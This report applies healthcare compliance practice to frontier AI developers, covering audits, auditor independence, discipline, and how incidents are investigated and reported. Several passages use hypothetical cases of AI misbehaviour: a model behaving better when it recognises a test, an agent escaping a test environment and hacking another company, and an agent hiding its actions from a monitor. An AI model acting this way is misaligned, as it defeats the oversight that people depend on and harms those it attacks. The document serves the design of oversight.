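Even a skilled auditor can spend too much time on documents. A 2017 guide from OIG and the Health Care Compliance Association, a professional body, suggests interviewing and observing staff to see whether they follow the policies, according to Arent Fox's *In A Must Read, New OIG Guidance Provides Practical Ways to Evaluate*. The guide also lists audits that include walking through the operation, according to JD Supra's *HCCA-OIG Resource Guide on Measuring Compliance Program Effectiveness*. If the auditors' files cite policies and minutes but no logs or conversations with the people who do the work, the auditors have learned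 what the company intends to do but little about what it does.

Another common failure is to find a problem and not fix it. Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding in which the company deletes records of misuse before investigators can study them, and the auditors recommend keeping flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. A manager can agree to this, set a deadline and then miss it. Repeatedly postponed deadlines are a warning sign, as is the same finding two years in a row. The auditors should close a finding only when they have seen evidence that the problem is fixed, and the board committee should receive a list of overdue fixes that names the person responsible for each.

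The people under audit may also influence what the auditors look at. A manager is more likely to ask the auditors to wait until after a launch, or to skip a system that her team is about to replace, than to refuse an audit outright. Either request may be sensible. The board can spot a pattern of such requests by comparing the risk ranking with the past two years of audits and looking for top risks that nobody has examined. The head of audit can make the influence harder to hide by recording every request to postpone or narrow an audit and showing the list to the board committee. Schuett warns that senior executives often still find informal ways to influence internal auditors, so he considers outside auditors an important complement.

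## Hiring an outside auditor

Executives have less power over an outside auditor than over an employee, but they may still choose the firm, pay it and decide whether to hire it again. OIG has dealt with this problem for more than twenty years at companies under corporate integrity agreements. It lets the company choose and pay its own independent review organization, but controls most of the process after that.

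### Reviewing a clinic's claims

HHS OIG's June 2026 *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with Family Health Care Associates, a Kentucky healthcare group, shows the current terms. The group has 90 days to engage a reviewer. It must send OIG the engagement letter, evidence of the reviewer's qualifications and a summary of all the work the reviewer has done for the group. OIG then has 30 days to reject the choice. OIG can also make the group replace a reviewer who later proves unqualified, biased or careless, and its decision is final.

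If the group itself dismisses the reviewer, it has to explain why to OIG within 30 days, which makes it harder to dismiss a reviewer for finding too much. OIG can also ask for the drafts exchanged between the reviewer and the group to see whether a finding was softened before the final version.

Each year OIG picks two of the group's facilities, and the reviewer draws a random sample of 100 paid Medicaid claims from each. For every claim, certified coders and licensed nurses or doctors check whether the patient needed the service, whether the chart documents it, and whether the code and the payment were correct. The reviewer must use the first random sample it draws, so it can't draw several and keep the one with the fewest errors. If a claim has no supporting records, the reviewer must count its full amount as an error and can't substitute another claim.

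The reviewer calculates the error rate in dollars:

error rate = (overpayments − underpayments) ÷ total paid for the claims in the sample

Suppose that one facility had 12,000 paid claims in the year, and that Medicaid paid $10,000 for the 100 in the sample.

| Finding | Claims | Net overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | $0 |
| Code too high, $40 too much each | 6 | $240 |
| No chart, so the full $120 counts each time | 3 | $360 |
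| Code too low, $40 too little | 1 | −$40 |
| Total | 100 | $560 |

Ten percent of the claims are wrong, but the error rate is 5.6 percent. The gap can be much larger. When OIG itself audited 100 claims from Deistic Home Health Care, it found 37 billed incorrectly, but only seven led to new overpayments, according to Home Health Line's *OIG report flags claim mistakes caused by gaps in documentation review*.

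The average net overpayment in the example is $5.60 per claim, or $67,200 across all 12,000 claims. Another random sample would have given a different figure, so the reviewer also calculates a 90 percent confidence interval, which runs from about $22,000 to $112,000. The group gets the benefit of the doubt and has 60 days to repay the lower amount, about $22,000.

HHS OIG has changed what a high error rate triggers. Some older agreements began with a sample of 50 claims. If the error rate reached 5 percent, the company had to pay for a larger sample and a review of the billing system that produced the errors. When OIG introduced this method in the early 2000s, the larger sample had to be big enough to estimate the total overpayment to within 25 percent, with 90 percent confidence. In the example, that would take nearly 700 claims.

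HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs*, last updated in September 2025, describe newer agreements that use a sample of 100 claims and have no error-rate threshold for requiring a larger one. The company repays the errors in the sample and works out whether it owes more. The June 2026 agreement also has no threshold, but it requires the company to repay the estimated errors across all its claims, however low the error rate. This seems better than a threshold, which would let a clinic with a 4.9 percent error rate avoid the larger sample required of a clinic at 5.1 percent.

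### Few releases and rare failures

Sampling suits medical claims because there are thousands of them and the payer's rules usually determine whether each one is correct. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days makes only three or four release decisions a year. An auditor can and should check all of them, because a sample could miss a decision that the company rushed.

Some records at an AI developer are numerous enough to sample. If the company granted staff access to model weights 5,000 times last year, an auditor can draw 100 of those grants and check that the right person approved each one. OIG's rules about using the first sample and counting missing records as errors would apply to these records almost unchanged.

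Sampling is much less reliable for dangerous behavior by a model, because that behavior may be rare. Suppose an auditor gives a model 100 chances to break out of a test environment and it never does. If the model's true rate of breaking out is *p*, the probability of 100 clean trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 percent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 percent. More trials lower the limit, but slowly:

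| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Failures at that rate in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A clinic can repay its errors, but a developer can't undo 30,000 break-ins.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A clinic has submitted most of the year's claims before it learns which facilities OIG has picked, so it can't improve those claims for the review. But a model may recognize a test and behave better during it. People who want to misuse a model also keep trying requests until something works, rather than choosing them at random.

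For these reasons, an auditor would probably learn more from skilled testers searching for failures, and from records of how the model behaved in real use, than from another 900 routine trials. The testers' search can prove that a danger exists but not that there is none, so the auditor should report how long they had, what tools they used and which parts of the system they couldn't reach.

### Compliance audits and adequacy reviews

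An auditor can check whether a developer followed its safety framework without judging whether the framework is adequate. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) call this a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review.

A developer might have a rule that any model scoring 60 percent on a set of hacking tests needs extra monitoring before wide release. A compliance auditor checks the dates and signatures to see whether the developer followed the rule. An adequacy reviewer asks whether a model that scores 55 percent is already dangerous, whether the tests measure the right skills and whether the monitoring would catch a real attack. The compliance auditor mostly needs access and patience, while the adequacy reviewer needs to know a great deal about hacking and AI, and other experts may still disagree with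 her.

Healthcare reviewers seldom have to judge whether Medicaid's payment rules are good, but OIG recently added a requirement closer to an adequacy review of the compliance program itself. Every corporate integrity agreement must now give the board an independent compliance expert, according to National Law Review's *OIG Overhauls Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2026). In the Kentucky agreement, the expert reviews how well the program works in the first and fourth years, and the board must respond in writing with a plan for acting on any recommendations.

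From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor for a compliance audit every year. METR interprets the duty as purely procedural, because the law doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the models are safe. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, and whether it published the required reports on its models, so a developer with a lax framework could pass every year.

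The audit could still have settled much of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal documents would have had to state whether the company had substantially complied, explain any material deviations, recommend corrections and sign the report. Under the Illinois law, the auditor also assesses the company's internal controls. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and the state can ask to see the full version.

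The EU Code of Practice comes closer to an adequacy review because it has outsiders test the models. According to METR's summary, the Code calls for independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is similarly safe to or safer than earlier ones, and recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. The two approaches would work well together because an outside expert can point out that a safeguard is too weak, and a compliance auditor can check six months later whether the company strengthened it.

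### Choosing a reviewer and giving it evidence

Few organizations both know how to audit and understand frontier AI. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer on five criteria. The table gives their ratings on three of these criteria.

| Reviewer | Knowledge of AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to protect secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC, Deloitte) | Low | High | High |
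| AI evaluation groups, such as METR and Apollo Research | High | Low | Medium |
| Management consultants | Low | Low | High |
| Specialist AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

No single kind of reviewer rates high in all three columns, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combinations, such as an accounting firm working with an evaluation group. The accounting firm can trace approvals while the evaluation group judges whether the tests behind them make sense. Homewood and colleagues warn that sharing the work can blur who is responsible for the conclusion. A simple remedy is for one firm to sign the whole report and name the parts where it relied on the other.

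The reviewer also needs the right evidence. Homewood and colleagues sort it into four types, which the rule about hacking tests can illustrate:

- Structural evidence shows how the company intends to govern itself. An organization chart might show that the person in charge of safeguards doesn't report to the person in charge of the launch.
- Procedural evidence shows how the company turns those intentions into instructions, such as an internal document that tells engineers when to switch on the monitoring.
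- Operational evidence shows what people do, and comes from sources such as interviews with the engineers about the last launch.
- Technical evidence comes from the systems themselves, including the monitoring software and its code.

Staff interviews can be especially useful, because employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they haven't told senior management. But they may hold back if they fear retaliation or if a successful launch will raise the value of their shares. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews with credible anonymity, which in a small team requires interviewing everyone.

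Homewood and colleagues then combine the options into three packages. In the least demanding, an accounting firm examines structural evidence, and the company tells the public only that a review took place. This would cost little but provide very little evidence of safety. In the most demanding, an accounting firm and outside experts examine all four types of evidence every 12 months. The company publishes a summary, shares the details privately with important outsiders, and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Even a yearly review may be too slow, so the reviewer, like the company's internal auditors, could return briefly before each release.

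A reader who learns that a company "passed an independent audit" can't tell how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper led by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this. They range from an audit of a particular system over a limited period to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The level describes how much confidence an audit can justify, so a safe company could have a low level because nobody has examined it closely. Customers could then ask for an audit's level as well as its result, and a company that advertised a quick review of its policies would have to label it as a quick review.

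### When the company pays its auditor

The White House accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. That leaves these decisions to the companies, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigor. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and might gain business from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord lacks these definitions.

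*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, adds that careless auditors can undercut careful ones. A thorough audit takes longer, costs more and finds more problems, so an executive has reason to buy a superficial one if nobody outside the company can tell the difference.

Auditors can also be too eager to keep a client. Homewood and colleagues note that this pressure may be stronger at small firms, where one large client can supply much of the revenue. They also note that selling other services to the same client creates another conflict of interest. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, and put a committee of each company's board in charge of hiring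 the auditor.

The best evidence on what to do about this comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the two-year experiment with the regulator and published the results in 2013. When each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as was usual, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did.

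For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat a random selection of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The share of plants that auditors falsely reported as meeting the limit fell by 80 percent, and the plants polluted less. Because the researchers introduced most of these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

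AI developers could adopt most of this. The six companies in the accord could pay into a common fund, and someone they don't control could assign each an auditor from a list of qualified firms. With so few qualified firms, the draw would have to exclude any that had helped design the company's controls. An assignment might need to last two or three years, because a new auditor takes months to learn how a developer works. A second firm could repeat ten of the first firm's checks each year.

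Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder. Someone can check an auditor's report of chimney smoke by repeating the measurement, or her report of an approval date by consulting a log, but there is no comparable check for her judgment that a safeguard is strong enough. For that judgment, the audit would have to rely on independent assignment, a fixed fee and publication of her reasons.

OIG's approach is less ambitious and would be easier to copy. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, but someone else can reject its choice, read the drafts and demand an explanation if the company dismisses the auditor. Illinois law does part of this by barring auditors with a financial interest in the developer and forbidding fees tied to the findings. But METR describes no power for the state to reject an auditor, and an auditor with a fixed fee may still want to please the developer to keep the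 contract next year.

At the least, the board committee should hire the auditor. Under the accord's timetable, companies are to hire an auditor a month before they aim to convene that committee. If the committee doesn't exist yet, executives will probably choose the auditor, and the committee should later be free to reverse their choice.

### The assessors OpenAI has named

OpenAI announced its outside assessors on 16 November, about six weeks before the accord's deadline for engaging an auditor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The assessors will work in a secure environment on the company's premises. The terms cover discussions with employees, how to resolve disputes and when the assessors can publish. They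 also include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which in auditing usually stop people from moving straight from the auditor to the company or back.

These evaluators are credible choices, but they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. After Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the program plausibly meets OpenAI's commitment under the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. Many AI safety researchers made the same complaint to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The program is a pilot, so OpenAI could still widen access.

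The four organizations also seem better suited to adequacy reviews than to compliance audits. They can test whether a monitor misses an attack or a model hides what it is doing. Someone else may have to check whether OpenAI assigned each new model the four risk tiers it promised in May, and whether the right people approved the release. An accounting firm could do much of that work with a list of the company's written promises and access to its files.

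## Disciplining and rewarding staff and executives

Suppose an auditor finds that a vice president released a model two days before the results of the last required test came back. The developer can tighten its approval process, but if it doesn't discipline the vice president, other executives will learn that they can ignore the rule.

The sentencing guidelines call for companies to offer incentives for compliance and to discipline employees who commit crimes or fail to take reasonable steps to prevent or detect them. OIG wants healthcare companies to publish the consequences of breaking their rules and apply them regardless of rank. Its 1998 hospital guidance suggested penalties ranging from an oral warning to dismissal. Rewards can be modest, such as a bonus for a manager whose department finds and fixes its own billing errors.

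### Reaching senior people

A company is more likely to dismiss a billing clerk than to punish the executive who set the clerk's targets, so OIG and prosecutors have developed ways to hold executives accountable.

One way to discipline executives is to take back their pay. In 2012 the drugmaker GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting drugs for unapproved uses. Its corporate integrity agreement let the company recover up to three years of a senior executive's bonuses and long-term incentives. It could do so for the executive's own significant misconduct, or for misconduct by subordinates that the executive knew or should have known about, unless it was an isolated case. The company could also pursue executives who had left. The agreement also removed a motive for the misconduct by barring the company from paying sales representatives according to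 sales in their own territories.

Many corporate integrity agreements also require named managers to certify each year that their departments comply with the rules. A manager who can't sign has to explain why in writing. Signing makes it harder for a manager to claim later that compliance was someone else's job, and knowingly signing a false certification can be a crime.

Under the federal food and drug law, executives can be convicted of a violation without proof that they intended it. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with rats in its Baltimore warehouse. Park, who was fined $250, had delegated sanitation to others, but he had the authority to fix the problem and hadn't done so.

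In May 2007 a company in the Purdue group, which made the opioid OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug by misleading doctors about its risk of addiction. The company's president, Michael Friedman, its chief lawyer, Howard Udell, and its former chief medical officer, Paul Goldenheim, pleaded guilty to misdemeanors as responsible officers, without admitting that they had known of the fraud. They agreed to pay a total of $34.5 million, and a judge sentenced each to three years' probation and 400 hours of community service.

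OIG then excluded the three men from federal health programs for 20 years, and the health department later cut the term to 12. Exclusion makes a person almost unemployable in healthcare, because the programs won't pay for anything he helps to provide. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the department could exclude them for this offense but hadn't properly explained why 12 years was the right length.

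The case shows how far personal liability can reach, but also how a company can offset its cost to executives. Massachusetts later alleged that Purdue's owners, the Sackler family, voted to pay Friedman $3 million and Udell $5 million after their convictions. A pay recovery rule therefore needs to forbid the company from compensating executives for the money they lose.

AI executives face no equivalent law. California's fines for violating a safety framework apply to the developer, and no agency can bar someone from running an AI company because a model they controlled caused harm. A developer could still adopt annual certifications voluntarily. The head of testing might certify that her team ran every required test on every model released that year, and list any exceptions.

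### Who gets punished

Healthcare companies seldom publish disciplinary records by rank, so it is hard to say how often senior people escape discipline. Evidence from other industries suggests that they often do. The law professor Brandon Garrett found that prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of the cases they settled with companies between 2001 and 2014. Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for, and roughly a tenth were branch managers or more senior. The bank's board took back large sums from two top executives only after the scandal became public.

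These figures don't prove bias by themselves, since companies have more junior staff than executives and junior staff may commit more of the violations that leave a record. A board could learn more by comparing penalties for similar violations. For example, if an engineer and a director both gave someone unauthorized access to model weights, the board could check whether they received the same penalty.

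### Punishing mistakes and hearing about them

Discipline can also discourage the reports that the rest of a compliance program depends on. A nurse who expects to lose her job over a wrong dose has a reason to say nothing if the patient recovers. In a 2018 federal survey of staff at 630 hospitals, questions about whether their hospital responded to mistakes without blame had the lowest score of any topic, with an average of 47 percent positive answers.

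Amy Edmondson of Harvard studied drug errors in eight hospital units in the 1990s and found that units whose nurses rated their managers and teamwork more highly had more recorded errors. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, found that staff in those units talked about mistakes more openly. The highly rated units were probably reporting a larger share of their errors, although eight units is a small sample.

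In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, gave a patient a paralyzing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught promptly admitted the mistake. The hospital fired her and didn't report the error to regulators, who learned of it from an anonymous tip. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, while the hospital faced no criminal charge. Some penalty was defensible, because Vaught had bypassed a safeguard on the drug cabinet and missed several warnings, but nurses' groups said that prosecuting her would discourage others from admitting errors.

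Many hospitals now try to follow an approach called "just culture", which the engineer and lawyer David Marx helped to popularize. The hospital supports someone who makes an honest slip, coaches someone who has drifted into a risky shortcut, and punishes someone who knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk. The penalty depends on the choice the person made, not on how badly the patient fared. An AI developer using this approach would treat an engineer who mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet the same way whether or not the model escaped, but would punish her if she hid the mistake.

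### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. In September, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made its reasoning harder for people to monitor. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats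 on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company found that disappearing messages were turned on in chats with Greenblatt.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety bodies, and OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found violations of "clear policies". AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the decisions to fire them "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". An internal memo praised the researchers' work and denied retaliation. However, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't directly answer when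 TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken.

Each researcher gave a different account of the reason:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
- Wang said that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, she said, and IT hadn't acted on her request to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.
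- Balesni said he was told that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to Koch and his co-authors, who point out that OpenAI had signed the White House accord, with its promise of outside evaluation, two days before the dismissals.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source for *The Information* or sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. They said that Korbak had followed the company's policies and norms as he understood them, while it was still writing some of its rules for the Hugging Face investigation. They also said that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they complain that if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

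They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. That hasn't happened so far. In November, OpenAI named four assessors, including METR.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman. According to Constantin, they asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November for answers.

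The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes a precedent, the 2024 dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner said that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers, and that OpenAI had told him he was being fired rather than warned because of a security memo he had sent to the board.

### What a fair process would have settled

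The public evidence doesn't show who is right about the October dismissals. OpenAI says the misconduct went beyond what the researchers have disclosed, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. Disappearing messages are also a legitimate worry, because they prevent a company from checking what its staff shared. But a fair process could have resolved much of the dispute without revealing secrets.

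Discipline would start with a written rule. A developer that asks staff to work with outside evaluators should tell those staff what they may share, through which channel, and who can approve an exception. If OpenAI had a dated policy against using disappearing messages for work, and the researchers had broken it, OpenAI could say so without disclosing what the messages contained.

The investigator should also be neutral. Korbak and Balesni had been examining OpenAI's failure, so the company had an interest in how they dealt with outsiders. An outside lawyer hired by the board's Safety and Security Committee would have been more credible than the company's security team. The lawyer would need to hear the researchers' side before anyone decided on a penalty.

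A reviewer would next check for retaliation. All three dismissed employees had posted publicly in September in favor of slowing AI development or about safety concerns. According to their letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development, so signing it can't by itself explain why the company dismissed these three. The reviewer would learn more from comparable cases, for example whether OpenAI had dismissed a product engineer who used disappearing messages with a supplier, or an assistant who opened the wrong email. She would also ask whether the same evidence would have led to dismissal if Korbak had been less involved with METR.

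Finally, the employee needs to be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the decision. The public letter the researchers wrote a week after losing their badges was a poor substitute for an appeal. OpenAI could have suspended their access to its systems, kept paying them, and given a board committee two weeks to review the case. This would have protected the company's secrets nearly as well as immediate dismissal.

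The same process should apply to executives. OpenAI investigated three researchers over how they handled information. It should just as carefully investigate the executives who reportedly dismissed security warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

### When the chief executive breaks the rule

A chief executive can overrule a safety framework's advisers without violating the framework. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The chief executive would violate the framework by hiding the decision from the board, or by going ahead after the board committee has said no. Only the board can then discipline the chief executive, and it may have less power to do so than it appears to.

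OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Fortune (2024) reports that three directors focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats. The directors had imposed the most severe penalty available without the support from employees and investors that they needed to make it last.

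Meta's directors would have even less leverage over their CEO, Mark Zuckerberg. He controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he could replace them, and they could hardly cut his pay because his salary is $1 a year.

Boards need penalties less severe than dismissal. A committee could suspend for six months a chief executive's authority to approve releases, withhold his next share grant or publish its finding against him. Staff are less likely to revolt over a suspension of authority than over a dismissal. The board should write these penalties into his contract before it needs them, because he will have more supporters once a dispute begins. These measures would do little against a founder who controls the votes, since only an outside authority could impose a lasting penalty on him.

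### Pay that rises with the share price

Employees at AI developers can earn most of their pay in shares. Suppose a vice president holds $40 million in shares and can earn a $50,000 bonus for following the safety framework. If skipping a two-week test prevented a 2 percent fall in the share price, it would save her $800,000, or 16 times the bonus.

Owning shares gives an executive a reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the company. But she can lose no more than her shares are worth, while a catastrophe could do far more harm to other people, and she may sell before it happens. A small safety bonus won't do much to change these incentives. The company could instead make her whole annual share grant depend on following its safety framework, and delay part of the grant for three years. It could pay the compliance officer and the people who judge test results mostly in cash.

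Delayed pay has a practical advantage in California, where the law makes it difficult for employers to take back wages they have already paid. The recovery rules that US stock exchanges adopted in 2023 don't solve this problem, because they cover only executive pay based on misstated accounts.

A company can also use pay recovery against its critics. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had used its exit documents to threaten departing employees with the loss of equity that had already vested if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's equity. A developer should therefore limit pay recovery to listed violations and have a board committee, not the person's manager, decide each case.

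### A schedule of consequences

Here is a short schedule that a developer could publish to its staff. The penalties are illustrative.

| Conduct | Usual consequence | Addition for executives |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest mistake and reports it promptly | No penalty; the company fixes the cause | None |
| Skips a required test through carelessness | Written warning and retraining | Loses a quarter of the year's share grant |
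| Knowingly releases a model without a required test or approval | Suspension or dismissal | Loses all unvested shares granted in the past three years |
| Alters a test result, or pressures someone else to | Dismissal | Same loss of shares |
| Sends permitted information to an approved evaluator through the wrong channel | Reminder, then a written warning if it happens again | None |
| Knowingly gives secrets to a competitor or an unapproved outsider | Dismissal and possible legal action | Same loss of shares |
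| Retaliates against someone who raised a concern | Dismissal | Same loss of shares |
| Reports a danger to an authority the law allows | No penalty | None |

The schedule allows dismissal for knowingly rushing a release as well as for a leak, and an executive forfeits the same shares in either case. A company under commercial pressure may be reluctant to accept this. The schedule also treats a breach of procedure with an evaluator less severely than a real leak. Korbak would have received a reminder if he had only used the wrong channel with METR, but he would have lost his job if he had knowingly passed model designs to someone without approval.

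Managers will still disagree about whether a colleague acted carelessly or knowingly. The compliance officer should record each decision and the reasons for it, and give the board committee a yearly summary of penalties by rank. The committee could then see if, for example, every engineer who skipped a test received a warning while every vice president who did so received an exception.

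## Investigating failures, correcting them and reporting them

A company must investigate a failure before it can fairly discipline anyone for it. It must also stop the harm, fix the cause and tell the people who need to know. OIG's seventh element, responding to offenses, covers these steps. The table applies this element to a radiology practice that billed Medicare twice for the same scans, and to a developer whose AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) broke into another company's computers.

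| Step | Radiology practice | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Copies the claims, the scan records and the software settings | Copies the agent's logs, its written reasoning and the exact version of the model |
| Stop the harm | Holds all unpaid scan claims | Ends the test and any similar ones, and cancels the passwords the agent used |
| Investigate independently | Uses someone from outside the billing department | Uses someone who neither designed the test nor let it continue |
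| Find the cause | Learns that an update resends any claim Medicare is slow to acknowledge | Learns how the agent got out, why it tried and why nobody stopped it |
| Correct it | Repairs the software and looks for other duplicates | Closes the route and changes whatever rewarded the agent for using it |
| Check the correction | Audits a sample of claims three months later | Has testers look for other routes out |
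| Tell the authorities | Reports the overpayment and returns it | Warns the victim and reports to the agencies that the law names |

The company can't leave the last step until it has finished the others, because legal deadlines usually start when it learns of the problem.

### Sixty days to return the money

Since 2010, a healthcare provider that receives too much from Medicare or Medicaid has generally had to report and return the money within 60 days of identifying the overpayment. If it knowingly keeps the money for longer, it can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, even if the original bill was an honest mistake.

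Companies used to argue about when they had "identified" an overpayment. In 2011 Robert Kane, who worked for the New York hospital group Continuum Health Partners, gave managers a list of about 900 claims that Medicaid might have overpaid because of a software fault. Continuum fired him four days later and took about two years to repay the money. It argued that the 60-day repayment period began only once it was certain which claims were wrong. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the period began when Kane's list put the company on notice, and the case settled the next year for $2.95 million.

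Medicare's current rule, in force since January 2025, is a compromise. A provider has identified an overpayment if it knows of one, or if it deliberately or recklessly avoids knowing. But it can suspend the repayment deadline for up to 180 days while it investigates in good faith whether the same cause produced other overpayments. If the radiology practice finds five duplicate claims on 1 March and starts looking for more at once, it could have until late October to repay them all. An AI developer that discovers one escape may also need months to find any others. But Medicare loses little by waiting for a refund, whereas a company hacked by an agent needs to change its passwords that day.

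OIG has had a protocol since 1998 for companies to disclose their own conduct that may have broken the law. A company that reports itself normally pays 1.5 times the government's loss. On a loss of $1 million, that is $1.5 million, whereas under the False Claims Act it would be $3 million plus a penalty for each claim. OIG also presumes that a company that discloses and cooperates doesn't need a corporate integrity agreement.

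### Does leniency bring confessions?

OIG reported that by 2020 it had resolved more than 2,200 self-disclosures and recovered more than $870 million. Those figures don't show how many of the companies came forward because of the discount, since the companies also had a legal duty to repay and reason to fear that an employee would file a qui tam suit first.

Better evidence comes from environmental law, where the Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, and also if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. But an earlier study by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the violations companies disclosed tended to be minor.

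Price-fixing cases show a stronger effect. In 1993 the Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first member of a cartel to confess before an investigation began. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. But each cartel member knew that another could confess first, and an AI developer usually has no partner who could do that. Leniency would probably lead to some reports from developers, but they would have less reason to report a serious incident that outsiders were unlikely to discover.

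### Reporting deadlines for AI developers

The state laws and the EU Code of Practice require reports of different events and set different deadlines. METR summarizes California's SB 53 as covering deaths or injuries from loss of control over a model or from unauthorized access to its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Under the statute, deception counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. New York and Illinois have similar laws with shorter deadlines. The EU Code covers a wider range of harm, including serious cybersecurity breaches in which nobody is hurt.

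Imagine that in March 2027, when all four sets of rules will be in force, an agent running on a model already on sale in Europe breaks into a hospital group's booking system. The developer learns the facts over a week.

| What the developer learns | California | New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: the agent broke in and copied passwords | No report due | No report due | 6 March (5 days) |
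| 2 March: it hid what it was doing from the company's monitor | 17 March (15 days), if this shows a greater risk of catastrophe | 5 March (72 hours), on the same condition | Covered by the first report |
| 3 March: the booking system has failed and emergency patients are in danger | 4 March (24 hours), if the incident already qualifies | 4 March (24 hours), on the same condition | 5 March (2 days), if this is a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
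| 8 March: a patient has died because of the failure | 23 March (15 days) | 11 March (72 hours) | 18 March (10 days) |

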